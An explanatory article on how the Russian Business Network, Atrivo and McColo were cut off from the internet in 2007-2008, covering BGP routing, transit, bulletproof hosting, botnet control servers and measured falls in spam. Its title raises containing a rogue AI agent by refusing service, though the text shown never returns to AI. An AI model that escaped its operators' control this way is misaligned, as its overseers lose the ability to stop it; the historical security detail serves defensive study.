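# The disconnection of the Russian Business Network and McColo, and whether refusing service could contain a rogue AI agent

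## How does a hosting company reach the internet, and who can cut it off?

McColo Corporation was a small web hosting company with its servers in an office tower in San Jose, California. On the afternoon of 11 November 2008, its two main internet providers, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, stopped carrying its traffic, and spam reaching inboxes worldwide fell by at least 65 percent. Krebs (2008), in *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?*, traced the drop to what was probably "a single, simple act". People still cite the case because two private companies got that result without a court order or an arrest, and because the spam came back over the following months.

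### Autonomous systems and routes

The internet consists of separately run networks that pass traffic to one another, with no centre that a company can plug into. An autonomous system is a network, or a group of networks under one operator, that announces its own addresses to the rest of the internet. Each has a unique number, according to BEREC (2024), the body of European telecoms regulators, and McColo's was 26780. An autonomous system can be a national telephone company or a hosting firm with a few racks of machines, though most are closer to the hosting firm. In January 2026 Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, counted about 77,900 autonomous systems, of which some 66,500 were "stubs", networks at the edge that carry no traffic for anyone else.

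Every server has a numerical address, and an autonomous system holds its addresses in blocks. McColo had two blocks, with 3,072 addresses in all. Other networks can reach a block only if they have a route to it, and they learn routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces a block to its neighbours, offering to receive traffic for those addresses. Each neighbour stores the announcement and passes it on with itself as the next stop. The neighbours' neighbours do the same, until routers on the other side of the world have a route.

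Route removals spread along the same chain. A network that can no longer reach a block of addresses sends its neighbours a withdrawal. According to Huston, a router that receives one checks the announcements it has stored from its other neighbours. If one of those still offers a path, the router switches to it and announces the new path onward. If none does, the router sends out its own withdrawal.

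Each network builds its own routing table from the routes its neighbours send, so no two tables are quite alike and there is no master copy. A network disappears from the internet when the neighbours that announce it stop doing so, and no authority can remove it by editing a central list.

### Transit and peering

A network connects to those neighbours through transit or peering. In transit, it pays an upstream provider to carry its traffic to and from the whole internet. Peering is when two networks agree to exchange traffic for their own customers only, often without payment.

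Transit is a commercial contract with a paying customer, whereas peering is usually agreed without a written contract. *Survey of Characteristics of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Adhikari, 2011) covered 142,210 peering agreements and found that 99.51 percent were handshake agreements with no written document.

Upstream providers and peers also differ in reach, and this difference matters most for a disconnection. An upstream provider announces its customer's addresses to every network it connects to. A peer uses those addresses only for itself and its own customers, since passing them on would mean carrying traffic for networks that don't pay it. A few very large carriers peer so widely that they reach the entire internet without buying transit, but a small hosting company has to buy it, usually from one or two sellers.

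### A host with two upstream providers

A hypothetical hosting company, Harbour, has a single block of addresses. It buys transit from two carriers, North and South, which also peer with each other. A household gets its internet service from a local company, Elm, which buys transit only from South.

Harbour announces its block to both carriers. South now has two routes to Harbour, a direct one and a longer one through North, which announces Harbour's block to its peers because Harbour is its customer. South prefers the direct route and announces it to Elm. When someone in the household opens a website at Harbour, the request goes from Elm to South to Harbour.

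Now South drops Harbour as a customer. The direct route is gone, but South's routers still have the announcement from North, so they switch to that route and pass the new path to Elm. The request now goes from Elm to South to North to Harbour. The household notices a short pause at most. South still carries traffic for the company it has just refused to serve, because refusing a customer and blocking its addresses are separate decisions.

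Then North drops Harbour as well. North has no other route to Harbour, so it sends a withdrawal to South, which has no other route either and sends one to Elm. Within minutes, a request from the household reaches a router that has no entry for that address and discards it. Harbour's servers are still running and its staff can still log in to them in person, but they are unreachable from almost everywhere else.

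The word "almost" is needed because of peering. If Harbour had also peered with Elm, Elm's own customers could still reach Harbour over the direct link, but Elm would not offer that route to South or to networks beyond it.

McColo's case went much the same way. Four days after the first cut, it found a new upstream provider, the European carrier Telia, which cancelled the connection within hours. Ferguson then posted a routing report in *McColo*, a thread on the mailing list of North American network operators. The report listed McColo's address blocks as "Withdrawn" and the network itself as "NOT Announced". Yet Künzler, of the Swiss provider Init Seven, could still see routes to McColo arriving through an exchange point in Los Angeles, a place where many networks meet to peer. McColo had lost its transit, but its peering link there was apparently still up. Künzler filtered out the routes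 and suggested that the exchange's operator might disconnect McColo as well.

Several parties can act against a host, but some can do much more than others. Any network can filter a host's addresses, but the filter protects only that network and the customers behind it. An exchange point can remove the host from its premises, and the host then loses its peers there. The upstream providers can cut the host off from nearly everyone at once, and a small host has few of them. The same routing report listed one upstream neighbour for McColo and no downstream ones, so no other network depended on it for a connection. Disconnecting a large carrier would cut off its innocent customers too, and one or two companies couldn't isolate it anyway because it has too many other links.

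### Why "depeering" is a loose word

Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing were McColo's upstream providers, and the service they ended was mostly transit. Most accounts of the Russian Business Network and McColo disconnections still use the word "depeering". CRN's *ISP McColo Shut Down After Connection Found To Spammers* explained peering and then, in the next sentence, reported that an "upstream" provider had disconnected McColo. Network engineers, including Ferguson, also used "depeering" this way.

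A true depeering had happened less than two weeks earlier, with quite different effects. At the end of October 2008, two large carriers, Sprint and Cogent, stopped exchanging traffic with each other in a business dispute. Epstein (2008), in *Sprint / Cogent*, described the effect on one smaller network, WV Fiber. Cogent had ended its peering with WV Fiber about a year before, but that had hardly mattered because WV Fiber bought transit from Sprint, which carried its traffic to Cogent. The dispute closed that route. Customers whose only connection was WV Fiber and customers whose only connection was Cogent could no longer reach each other, though both groups could still reach the rest of the internet. Anyone with a second provider could route around the break.

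Depeering can stop two networks' customers from reaching each other, though often it doesn't. A network that loses all its transit becomes unreachable from most of the internet. It also has stronger grounds for complaint than a network that loses peering, because it has paid for a service under contract, while an informal agreement to exchange traffic commits either side to little. McColo's upstream providers ended its transit, so "disconnection" is a more accurate term than "depeering" for what happened to it.

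### Bulletproof hosting

An ordinary hosting company eventually takes a server down when someone shows that it is distributing malware or imitating a bank. Bulletproof hosting is sold on the promise that customers' servers will stay online despite complaints. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, defines a bulletproof provider as one that "knowingly and intentionally" markets and leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. These providers do not respond in good faith to subpoenas or victims' complaints, and some demand so much documentation that takedown requests stall.

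Knowledge and intent are hard to establish from outside. In *FIRE*, Stone-Gross, Kruegel and colleagues built a system to find rogue networks automatically. They wanted to define a rogue network as one that criminals control or that knowingly profits from them, but accepted that only a thorough police investigation could show this. Instead, they defined it as a network with a good deal of malicious activity that continues for a long time despite complaints. The vast majority of the networks they monitored removed malicious machines in less than ten days on average. In 361 autonomous systems the average was longer, and some malicious content stayed up for the entire monitoring period, which lasted more than a year.

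Customers of a bulletproof host pay for that difference in lifetime. Providing it leaves the host exposed, because the host can ignore every complaint about its customers but still depends on upstream providers that may be less tolerant. A speaker at the anti-abuse working group of RIPE, the forum of European network operators, described the typical dedicated bulletproof host as a "leaf", with upstream links and no networks downstream. McColo appeared the same way in the routing report.

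Writers usually discuss three hosts of this period together and often conflate their dates. The Russian Business Network, which operated from St Petersburg, went offline in November 2007. Atrivo, an American company also called Intercage, lost its connections in 2008, followed by McColo later that year. Security researchers, including Stone-Gross and colleagues, judged all three to be rogue networks, but nobody had charged McColo with a crime when it was disconnected.

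### The botnet and its weak point

The fall in spam still needs explaining, because McColo had about three thousand addresses and far more machines than that were sending the world's spam.

Much of the spam came from home computers. Criminals infected them with malicious software that ran unnoticed and waited for instructions. Each infected computer was a bot, and a group of them under one remote operator was a botnet. The largest botnets were known by the names security companies had given their software, such as Srizbi, Rustock, Mega-D and Cutwail. Their operators rented them to spammers, who signed in remotely and used them to send advertisements for counterfeit pills or watches by the billion.

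The instructions came from a few command-and-control servers. According to Stone-Gross and colleagues, operators of that time typically used one of two arrangements. In the older one, the operator ran a chat server, and the bots joined a channel where commands appeared as messages. In the other, the operator ran a web server, and each bot contacted it at intervals to check for new work. A Cutwail bot, for instance, sent a web request in a recognisable format and got back one or more programs to run. Because the bots opened the connection in both arrangements, they only needed to find the server, and the operator did not need to keep track of where a hundred thousand home computers were.

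The split between many senders and few controllers had an advantage beyond convenience. Mail providers block spam largely by listing the addresses that send it, and a botnet sends from so many addresses that a blocked one is no great loss. The control servers sent no spam themselves, so they stayed off the lists. Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric told Krebs that the company did watch the spam blacklists for its customers' addresses, and that the lists would never have flagged the control servers at McColo. (Some security researchers found it hard to believe that the upstream providers had noticed nothing.)

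The arrangement depended on a few machines staying reachable. Without a control server, a bot has no message to send and no list of recipients. Operators therefore had good reason to put those servers with a host that ignored complaints, and several had evidently chosen McColo. After McColo's upstream providers withdrew its routes, bots all over the world kept trying to contact servers they could no longer reach. Krebs put the number of these bots in the hundreds of thousands.

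Operators in Ferguson's thread discussed other ways to block the traffic. An internet provider that blocked McColo's addresses at its own border would stop spam from infected computers among its own customers, but spam would keep arriving from infected computers elsewhere. An upstream provider might have kept McColo as a customer and blocked only the connections from bots, but it would have needed to know which ports (the numbered channels that separate one kind of traffic from another) the bots were using, and some bots could change them. Chris Lewis, one of the participants, added that a provider would find an outright disconnection easier to defend commercially than selective filtering that it would probably have to keep secret.

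The disconnection did not clean the infected computers or alter the control servers. This became clear on 15 November, when McColo regained service through Telia for a few hours. The servers were still in the San Jose building with the same addresses, so the bots could reach them again. *Another one bytes the dust*, a notice from Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation whose blocklists many mail providers use, recorded that bots controlled by McColo's servers were sending spam again during those hours. An operator who could restore contact, either by reviving the old addresses or by directing the bots to new ones, would regain the whole botnet without infecting any new machines. Some bots already carried code for finding a replacement server on their own.

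## How were the Russian Business Network, Atrivo and McColo disconnected?

The Russian Business Network went offline first, then Atrivo, then McColo. When each of the first two was disconnected, some of its customers moved to the next host.

### The Russian Business Network, November 2007

By the autumn of 2007 security researchers knew the Russian Business Network (RBN) well, but hardly anyone else had heard of it. The Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks malware, ran malicious programs on test machines and recorded where they connected. Its *AS40989 RBN AS RBusiness Network* ranked RBN tenth among 1,447 autonomous systems by the number of different malicious programs that contacted it over the web. Criminals usually moved their servers from one provider to another, but at RBN they could leave them in place. One password-stealing program, Gozi, reported to a single address there for about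 nine months. Shadowserver sent RBN takedown notices, but nobody there acted on them. It also considered naming the network publicly, but held back after other researchers objected.

On 13 October 2007 the Washington Post published articles by Brian Krebs on the Russian Business Network (RBN) and its customers, and Wired covered the company the same month. An RBN spokesman who went by "Jaret" told Wired that the accusations rested on guesswork. While preparing his articles, Krebs had looked for someone who was blocking RBN's addresses and found James McQuaid, a programmer. In *Darkness At Dawn*, McQuaid (2008) recalls that he began looking for the network's servers after intruders took over his child's computer within three weeks of its setup.

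RBN's main address blocks disappeared from the internet at about 21:00 UTC on 6 November, by Shadowserver's estimate. It is less clear who removed them. The Washington Post's *Most sophisticated cyber criminal networks* (2007) reported that several of RBN's main upstream providers had cut ties with it and that RBN then gave up most of its addresses. According to SC Media's *Russian Business Network disappears again after move to China*, the last provider left after the press reports. Neither SC Media nor Shadowserver named any of the providers. McQuaid adds that the FBI had pressed the Russian government, but does not say how he knew. But Ferguson, who worked for the security company Trend Micro, at first told Higgins (2007), in *Russian Business Network Disappears*, that RBN was probably spreading out its operations to escape the publicity.

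New addresses came into use almost at once, registered to companies with Chinese names. News reports said that RBN had bought seven blocks of addresses and moved to China or Taiwan. Matthew Richard of iDefense, a security intelligence firm owned by VeriSign, told SC Media that RBN had customers on the new network on the evening of Wednesday 7 November. The next day RBN vanished from what Richard called its Chinese base. He doubted that RBN had switched the network off itself, because it would have lost money and customers. He thought an upstream provider might have noticed RBN and cut it off, but nobody knew for certain.

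Spamhaus did not believe RBN had ever been in China. Its chief information officer, Richard Cox, called the Chinese names a "deliberate smokescreen". Spamhaus' *RBN as Chinese as Caviar & Borscht* (2007) gave two reasons. RBN had obtained the addresses from RIPE, whose registry serves Europe and Russia, but a network in China would normally get them from the Asian registry. When the old routes disappeared, the new blocks appeared behind the same upstream network as before.

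RBN probably left its servers where they were and gave them new addresses. Richard's evidence about customers shows that the new addresses worked, but not where the machines were. Spamhaus's evidence about the path that traffic took isn't proof either, since an operator can tunnel traffic from one country to a connection in another. But it is hard to see why RBN would move its servers to Asia within a day or so and keep its old upstream network. Richard also mentioned that RBN had once used a similar manoeuvre to make a network appear to be in Panama.

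If so, RBN needed only addresses that nobody yet associated with it, not a new provider. By 16 November, Spamhaus could see only one of the new blocks on the internet, and it found no web servers there. But RIPE had apparently not revoked the allocations, so RBN could have announced the other blocks again at any time.

McQuaid and other researchers tracked the company's customers as they moved to Panama, Malaysia, China and the United States, where they used two hosts, Optical Jungle and Atrivo. Shadowserver concluded that occasional takedowns would do little to stop criminals from distributing malware. It found it "disconcerting" that RBN went offline only after two press outlets took an interest, so it wanted researchers to publish the names of rogue networks routinely.

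### Atrivo, September 2008

Emil Kacperski ran Atrivo, also known as Intercage, from the San Francisco Bay Area. Some criminals were using both Atrivo and RBN well before RBN went down. One malicious program that Shadowserver tested in March 2007 fetched files from servers at both. By November 2007 McQuaid was writing to other researchers about former RBN customers on Atrivo's addresses, and in March 2008 he surveyed Atrivo's whole network.

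McQuaid, Jart Armin and Matt Jonkman used the survey in their study *Atrivo - Cyber Crime USA*, which HostExploit's *Report Slams U.S. Host as Major Source of Badware* (2008) announced on 28 August. They combined their own measurements with findings from Spamhaus, StopBadware and other groups, and accused Atrivo of failing to respond to complaints since 2004. According to the news report *Accused of Tolerating Scammers, an ISP Goes Dark* (2008), they judged 78 percent of the domains and mail servers on Atrivo's network to be hostile.

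Esthost, an Estonian web host accused in the study, called it a smear. Poltev (2008), in *Hostexploit report/Intercage/Esthost*, pointed out that the study's own data showed four times as many infections at Google as at Atrivo, at about the same rate. Konstantin Poltev worked for Esthost, so he had a motive to attack the study, and he admitted that the firm had "abuse issues". But he had found a real weakness in counting infections, which cannot distinguish a host that shelters criminals from one whose customers are victims. The case against Atrivo depended more on years of unanswered complaints.

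After Krebs wrote about the study, the argument moved to the mailing list of North American network operators. On 29 August Evron (2008), in a message titled *Washington Post*, asked who was selling transit to Atrivo and whether those companies had seen the story. Within five hours Ferguson (2008), in *GLBX De-Peers Intercage*, applauded Global Crossing for dropping Atrivo. Ferguson worried only that the publicity would make the criminals move elsewhere, as RBN's customers had.

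The campaigners could see whom to approach next because anyone with access to a routing table can look up a host's upstream providers, though the routes can be hard to interpret. In *only WV FIBER now peering with Atrivo / Intercage* (Evron, 2008), a thread from 6 September, operators argued over how many providers Atrivo had left. Anton Kapela saw a route that still seemed to run through Global Crossing, but his test traffic reached Atrivo through WV Fiber. Danny McPherson then checked six hours of data and found Atrivo announcing 32 address blocks, some of them overlapping, through WV Fiber and a second provider, Bandcon. Most of the blocks went through both, so neither company could have taken Atrivo offline alone.

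Atrivo was also looking for new providers. On 12 September Sachs (2008) told the list that Atrivo had found "a new willing partner", a small San Francisco company called Pacific Internet Exchange. Lamar Owen, another operator, noticed that Pacific's published terms guaranteed a transit customer its connection as long as the customer kept to the rules. Christopher Morrow replied that a provider could get around such a clause by leaving the link up but accepting no routes over it, so that the customer could reach nobody.

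Pacific came under pressure from two sides. Paul Wall used the list to ask three larger carriers, Cogent, AboveNet and NTT, to stop carrying Atrivo's routes. The same day, Spamhaus put Pacific itself on its blocklist. Mail systems serving about 1.5 billion mailboxes used that blocklist, so Pacific risked having its own mail rejected for the sake of one customer.

By 21 September, WV Fiber and Bandcon no longer served Atrivo, and Pacific was its only provider. Pacific withdrew Atrivo's routes at 2:25 that morning, Eastern time. Kacperski said that Pacific gave no explanation and that he suspected Spamhaus was behind it. The timing is consistent with his suspicion, but Pacific did not comment. On the Monday, he said he had to "basically start all over". He was looking for another provider and had no idea how long that would take.

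After about 36 hours, UnitedLayer, another seller of transit, agreed to carry Atrivo. Darknet, a security news site, reported that the condition was a complete break with Esthost, which many people blamed for most of the abusive traffic. In *Re*, Russell Mitchell (2008) of Intercage told the operators' list that he had spent from Monday afternoon through Tuesday morning switching off every machine leased to the company's worst client, and that Intercage had also removed a second troublesome customer, Hostfresh. List members disagreed about his promises. In *the Intercage mess*, Pitcock (2008) thought that a firm now cooperating with its critics should have a chance to prove itself, and could be shut off again if it failed. Ferguson answered that five years of malicious activity was enough.

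Global Crossing wrote to UnitedLayer that it had removed Intercage for breaking its rules and would not have it back "under any circumstance". UnitedLayer refused to act on the message. Global Crossing then filtered Intercage's addresses on its own network, and 75 percent of the websites at Intercage became unreachable, according to Softpedia's *The Intercage depeering whack-a-mole game continues*. Softpedia describes the link between the two carriers as peering, but a peer's filter would have hidden the sites only from Global Crossing and its customers. Either UnitedLayer also relied on Global Crossing for transit, or the 75 percent applied only to some users. After a series of documented abuse reports, UnitedLayer ended its contract with Intercage. Richard Donaldson told The Register that he believed Intercage was genuinely trying to reform but that "there was just too much to do". Computerworld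 later dated the shutdown to September, and Spamhaus to October.

Many of the customers had left by the day Pacific withdrew the routes. That day Ferguson (2008), in *Atrivo/Intercage*, warned other operators not to be fooled, because many of the address blocks had already moved. His example was Cernel, a network whose only upstream provider was the European carrier Tiscali. One critic on the list alleged that Cernel was just another of Kacperski's companies. Ferguson thought instead that people in Eastern Europe were running the whole operation and that Kacperski was "just a pawn".

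Others went to McColo. In Computerworld's *ISP cut off from Internet after security concerns*, Cox said that criminal activity at McColo had increased after Intercage shut down. Investigators told Spamhaus that many of the command-and-control servers at McColo had started out at Atrivo. The investigators' evidence is stronger because it concerns particular servers, not just an overall rise in activity.

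### McColo, November 2008

McColo's IP addresses came from the North American registry, and its website gave a postal address in Delaware, but Spamhaus believed that whoever controlled it was in Moscow. According to later accounts, the founder was Nikolai, a 19-year-old Russian student and hacker, and the company was named after his nickname, Kolya McColo.

Its customers did more than send spam. Researchers found up to 40 child pornography sites there at one time, along with sites that frightened visitors into buying fake antivirus software. One server held details of more than 500,000 stolen bank and card accounts, according to Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* (2008).

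McColo also hosted programs that collected email addresses for spammers. Project Honey Pot, a volunteer effort to trace such programs, gave each of more than 20,000 participating websites a unique email address, hidden from people but readable by programs. The project recorded which computer visited the page and when, so if spam later arrived at the address, it could identify the computer that had collected it. Matthew Prince, the project's founder, told Krebs that programs at McColo had accounted for more than 30 million messages to these addresses since June 2006.

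Sources disagree on how many botnets McColo served. Krebs named four. Computerworld's first article listed five, adding Gheg, and took its list from a study by the researchers who had investigated McColo. Computerworld's second article included Sinowal, which would make six. The counts differ partly because Sinowal stole bank details, so someone explaining the fall in spam has little reason to include it.

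Ten researchers, including Ferguson, had worked on McColo in an effort that began two years earlier. They complained to the company first. Ferguson said that when McColo responded at all, it played a "shell game", perhaps changing the address of a single domain. Cox also said that McColo moved suspect sites around its network and tried to erase the traces. Spamhaus had been warning about the company for several years. A federal official told Krebs that the authorities were investigating too, but had found it hard to build a case that would persuade a jury that McColo was complicit.

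Krebs spent four months collecting what security companies knew. On Monday 10 November he sent it to the providers that carried more than 90 percent of McColo's internet connection, according to his first report, which Ferguson forwarded to other researchers. These providers could act whether or not McColo cooperated. Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric told Krebs that the company looked into it, saw the scale of the problem and said "Holy cow!" Claburn (2008), in *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*, quotes the rest of Ng's answer: "Within the hour we had terminated all of our connections to them."

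Spam fell at about 4:30 pm Eastern time on Tuesday 11 November. The time of Global Crossing's disconnection is harder to establish because the company refused to discuss McColo. Computerworld could confirm only Hurricane Electric's disconnection on the Tuesday, while Spamhaus dated both to Wednesday 12 November. Hurricane Electric may have disconnected McColo first and Global Crossing some hours later. InternetNews' *Media Spotlight Scatters a Botnet Host* noted that McColo still had a few tenuous links through other networks, which is consistent with the stray peering routes that Künzler saw days later.

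The ten researchers published their study, *McColo: Cyber Crime USA*, on the Wednesday, too late to have prompted Hurricane Electric's decision, but Krebs had already taken their evidence to the providers. Ng said that before the Washington Post's approach "there was no compelling overall picture". That may be partly an excuse, given how long Spamhaus had been complaining, but each complaint about McColo had concerned one server or one site. Krebs put them together and took them to the companies that could end the service. He was also going to publish, so his questions came with a deadline, while an abuse department could leave a complaint in the queue.

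### How the three cases compare

The table shows how many days passed before each network first lost all service. The count starts when the first Washington Post article appeared for RBN, when the HostExploit study appeared for Atrivo, and when Krebs contacted the providers for McColo.

| | RBN | Atrivo | McColo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream providers that had to act | Several, not named | At least four, then a fifth | Two |
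| Time from exposure to loss of service | 24 days | 24 days | 1 day |
| Time until service resumed | About a day | About 36 hours | 4 days |
| How long the new service lasted | A day or two | Days, perhaps longer | Hours |

Atrivo survived for weeks because it had several providers and kept finding more. Whenever one left, the others carried its traffic, which gave Atrivo's customers warning and time to move. McColo had two main providers, and Krebs wrote to both on the same day. Both had to act for the disconnection to work, but they didn't have to agree with each other.

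Global Crossing served both American hosts, Atrivo and McColo. It dropped Atrivo on 29 August, and in September it filtered Atrivo's addresses when UnitedLayer took the firm on. It carried McColo for another ten weeks, although Spamhaus had been warning about McColo for years, and never explained why. Judging by these two cases, Global Crossing acted against one host at a time, after someone had publicly made the case against that host, and did not look for similar hosts among its customers.

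McColo took the longest of the three to get back online and stayed online for the shortest time before it was cut off again. This was probably partly because it had suddenly lost both its providers. Transit sellers had also become warier after seeing what happened to Pacific and UnitedLayer, and McColo was in the newspapers all week. It got back online through a reseller of Telia's service, and Spamhaus assumed the reseller had not heard the news. Three cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

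The hosts' customers could get back online much more easily than the hosts. Kacperski had to persuade a transit provider to accept a notorious firm, whereas a botnet operator only had to rent a server somewhere else, under any name. Joe Stewart of the security company SecureWorks told Computerworld that criminal forums were full of "wanna-be McColos", and Cox thought that many operators already had standby sites with other hosts. Ferguson expected McColo's customers to set up again elsewhere, but he thought forcing them to move was useful because it would cost them money and let researchers watch where they went.

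## How far did spam fall, and for how long?

After McColo's disconnection, mail system operators reported drops in spam of anywhere from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus accepted that the drop could vary between providers, but not by that much. It thought people were counting spam at different points.

Many mail servers check a blocklist as soon as a connection opens, and Spamhaus's lists stop most botnet spam at that point. People who counted only the mail that got past these lists had never seen most of the spam from McColo's botnets, so they hardly noticed when it stopped.

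Suppose a server receives 1,000 spam attempts a day, 800 of them from botnets, and its blocklist blocks 95 percent of the botnet spam and none of the rest, so 240 messages get through. If 600 of the botnet attempts then stop, total attempts fall by 60 percent, but the number of messages getting through falls only from 240 to 210, or 12.5 percent.

### Which falls were real?

Most of the large counts showed spam falling by between 50 and 70 percent. Spamhaus saw raw delivery attempts fall by about 60 percent. John, Moshchuk and colleagues, in *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, monitored some 200,000 addresses at the University of Washington and recorded a fall of almost 60 percent. Marshal8e6, which sold mail filters, measured a fall of 70 percent, according to *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008). Google's review of the year's spam, *2008* (2009), also reported 70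 percent, for the business mail that Google filtered. Symantec estimated the fall at about 50 percent, according to *Spam Back to 80 Percent Pre-McColo* (Hines, 2008).

The day after the disconnection, IronPort, a mail security company owned by Cisco, told Computerworld that spam had fallen 41 percent, from an average of 190 billion messages a day in October to a rate of 112 billion (*Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*, 2008). In *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (2009), Henry Stern of IronPort put the fall at two thirds. McColo had gone offline only in the afternoon, so the earlier figure probably included many hours of normal spam.

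One report of a 90 percent fall probably had little to do with McColo. A mail operator wrote in Ferguson's thread that spam had dropped from about 400,000 attempts a day to fewer than 40,000. But the operator was counting from 5 November, six days before the disconnection, and posted only about six hours after it.

Figures for spam as a share of all mail are also misleading because a large fall in spam can barely change them. Microsoft's filters blocked 98.4 percent of messages in the first half of 2008 and 97.3 percent in the second, according to Pinsent Masons' *97% of email is spam, says Microsoft*. That means they blocked about 62 messages for each one they let through in the first half, and about 36 in the second. If the amount of mail they let through stayed constant, the amount they blocked fell by about 41 percent. Microsoft attributed the change to McColo's disconnection, but that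 cannot be the whole explanation, because only the last seven weeks of the half-year came after it. Even if all spam had stopped for those weeks, the half-year's total would have fallen by only 27 percent.

### One provider's filters

In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) followed mail through the successive filters of one British internet provider. The provider had about 150,000 customers, both individuals and small and medium-sized businesses. The data ran from 6 October to 24 November 2008, covering five weeks before the disconnection and almost two after it.

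Spam dropped sharply from the Tuesday of the disconnection, and the daily total became more regular. It had swung widely until then, which Clayton took as a sign that a few large senders produced much of the spam. Legitimate mail held fairly steady throughout, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so a change in the provider's customers or equipment is unlikely to explain the change in spam.

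The provider tried to discard spam before it reached the last filter, which examined the content of each message and took a lot of computing power. Depending on the customer, it refused mail from addresses on a blocklist, mail to recipients who did not exist, and mail from senders that broke the technical rules of delivery. It also used greylisting, in which a server rejects an unfamiliar sender's first attempt and accepts the second, because spam software seldom tries again. These early checks removed between 32 and 56 percent of each day's spam before the disconnection and about 43 percent afterwards.

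Two of the checks became much less useful. The check for non-existent recipients, which the provider applied for only a few customers, had rejected 900,000 messages on some days. After the disconnection it rejected about 50,000 a day, a fall of up to 94 percent. Spam as a whole fell far less, so the botnets at McColo had probably been sending to long lists of guessed or outdated addresses. The spammers who were still active seem to have had better lists.

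Blocklist rejections also fell by more than total spam did. The lists had been good at catching the bots that McColo's customers controlled, and those bots stopped sending, so a larger share of the remaining spam came from senders that were not on the lists. This evidence is more limited, because the provider used the check for few customers and was adjusting it during the study, which left usable data only for the first half of November.

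In a post with the same title on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, Clayton asked whether the disconnection had removed only spam that was "easy to block". Virus Bulletin, in *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009), concluded from the study that most of the fall came at the early checks, and that users whose filters relied on blocklists would have seen little change in their inboxes. The figures don't fully support this. The early checks removed 43 percent after the disconnection, which is near the middle of the earlier range, so the content filter's load probably fell by about the same proportion as total spam when compared with an ordinary day before the disconnection. It fell by less when compared with the heaviest days, because the early checks had removed much of the extra spam on those days. Clayton did not measure how much spam reached people's inboxes.

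### Srizbi, seen from four places

Clayton's data could not show which botnets had stopped sending. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) identified Srizbi by the unusual way its bots opened connections.

Before a computer delivers mail, it sends the receiving server a short packet to request a connection. Its settings include how much data the sender can accept at once (the window size) and how many routers the packet may pass through (the time to live). Each operating system has characteristic values for these settings. Srizbi used its own network driver to get around firewalls, and the driver's values matched no known operating system. Stern published the fingerprints of two versions. Version 1 had a window size of 24,000 and a time to live of 128, and version 2 had 6,144 and 255. Mori and colleagues added variants that differed in one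 other setting, which depends on the type of internet connection.

The fingerprint was a very reliable sign of spam. At one of the observation points in April 2008, computers with the main version 1 fingerprint sent 7,252,084 spam messages and 41 legitimate ones.

Mori and colleagues had four observation points, with different records from each:

| Observation point | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
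| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Connection packets and mail logs | February to July 2008 |
| Medium-sized company in Tokyo | Connection packets and mail logs | April to July 2008, late December 2008 to April 2009 |
| Site on GEMnet2, a research network | Mail logs only | August 2008 to April 2009 |
| Link between the United States and Japan | Connection packets only, for 15 minutes a day | July 2007 to April 2009 |

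They used the records from Wisconsin and Tokyo to estimate the size of the botnet. Call the number of bots that reached Wisconsin on a given day N(A), the number that reached Tokyo N(B), and the number that reached both N(A,B). The method assumes independence, which means that a bot that mails Tokyo is neither more nor less likely than any other bot to mail Wisconsin. If so, the share of Tokyo's bots that also appear at Wisconsin equals the share of all bots that appear at Wisconsin, or N(A,B)/N(B) = N(A)/N, where N is the size of the whole botnet. Solving for N gives:

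N = N(A) × N(B) / N(A,B)

For example, if 170,000 bots reached Wisconsin, 120,000 reached Tokyo and 85,000 reached both, the botnet would have 240,000 members. From their real counts for 9 to 29 April 2008, Mori and colleagues estimated 210,000 to 275,000 active bots a day. SecureWorks had estimated 315,000 for the same month. Stern counted an average of 140,000 a day over 2008, a minimum, because he included only bots that had contacted IronPort's sensor.

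The assumption of independence is doubtful. John and colleagues found that Srizbi's operators divided its bots among several control servers, which sent different kinds of spam, some in different languages. A bot sending English advertisements might well have mailed Wisconsin but not Tokyo. That would make the overlap between the two places smaller than chance predicts, and the formula would give too high a number. Bots that stayed online all day would cause the opposite error, because they were more likely to reach both. Mori and colleagues also had to treat each internet address as one computer, although some computers change address within a day.

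### How much of the fall was Srizbi?

The Tokyo company's logs show how much of its spam came from Srizbi before and after the disconnection:

| Month | All spam (millions) | From Srizbi (millions) | Srizbi's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 (from the 7th) | 20.1 | 7.5 | 37% |
| May 2008 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 43% |
| June 2008 | 25.1 | 11.3 | 45% |
| July 2008 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 31% |
| January 2009 | 10.9 | 0.6 | 6% |
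| February 2009 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 8% |
| March 2009 | 13.5 | 0.2 | 2% |

Between April 2008 and January 2009, the monthly total fell by 9.2 million messages and Srizbi's part fell by 6.9 million, about three quarters of the fall. But the April log covers only 24 days. Per day, spam fell by 58 percent rather than 46, and Srizbi accounts for about 60 percent of the drop. If the comparison starts in May, June or July, which are complete months, Srizbi's share is between 71 and 76 percent, so three quarters is a reasonable estimate for this company.

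The company's records don't show how much of the fall happened on 11 November, because they stop at the end of July and resume on 26 December. Srizbi's recorded output had already halved between June and July, four months before McColo's disconnection, and it could have fallen further or recovered before November.

Data from the link between the United States and Japan fill part of this gap. Version 1 of Srizbi first appeared there on 7 August 2007 and spread steadily for more than a year. Version 2 appeared in late October 2008. Both disappeared on the day of the disconnection, so they very likely shared control servers at McColo. About two weeks later, when the operators had regained control of some of their bots, only version 2 came back. It never became as common as version 1 had been. In February 2009, Microsoft added Srizbi to its malware removal tool for Windows.

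Stern reports that Srizbi was again sending 60 percent of all spam by early February, but Mori and colleagues found that its share in Tokyo was only 8 percent that month. Stern counted mail sent to spam traps (addresses that exist only to collect spam). Srizbi's share had long been larger in the traps than in Tokyo, but not by nearly enough to explain this gap. Marshal8e6 also considered Srizbi effectively inoperative in late January, according to ITWeb. Stern's figure may be right for IronPort's traps, but it is probably wrong for spam in general.

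### When did spam return?

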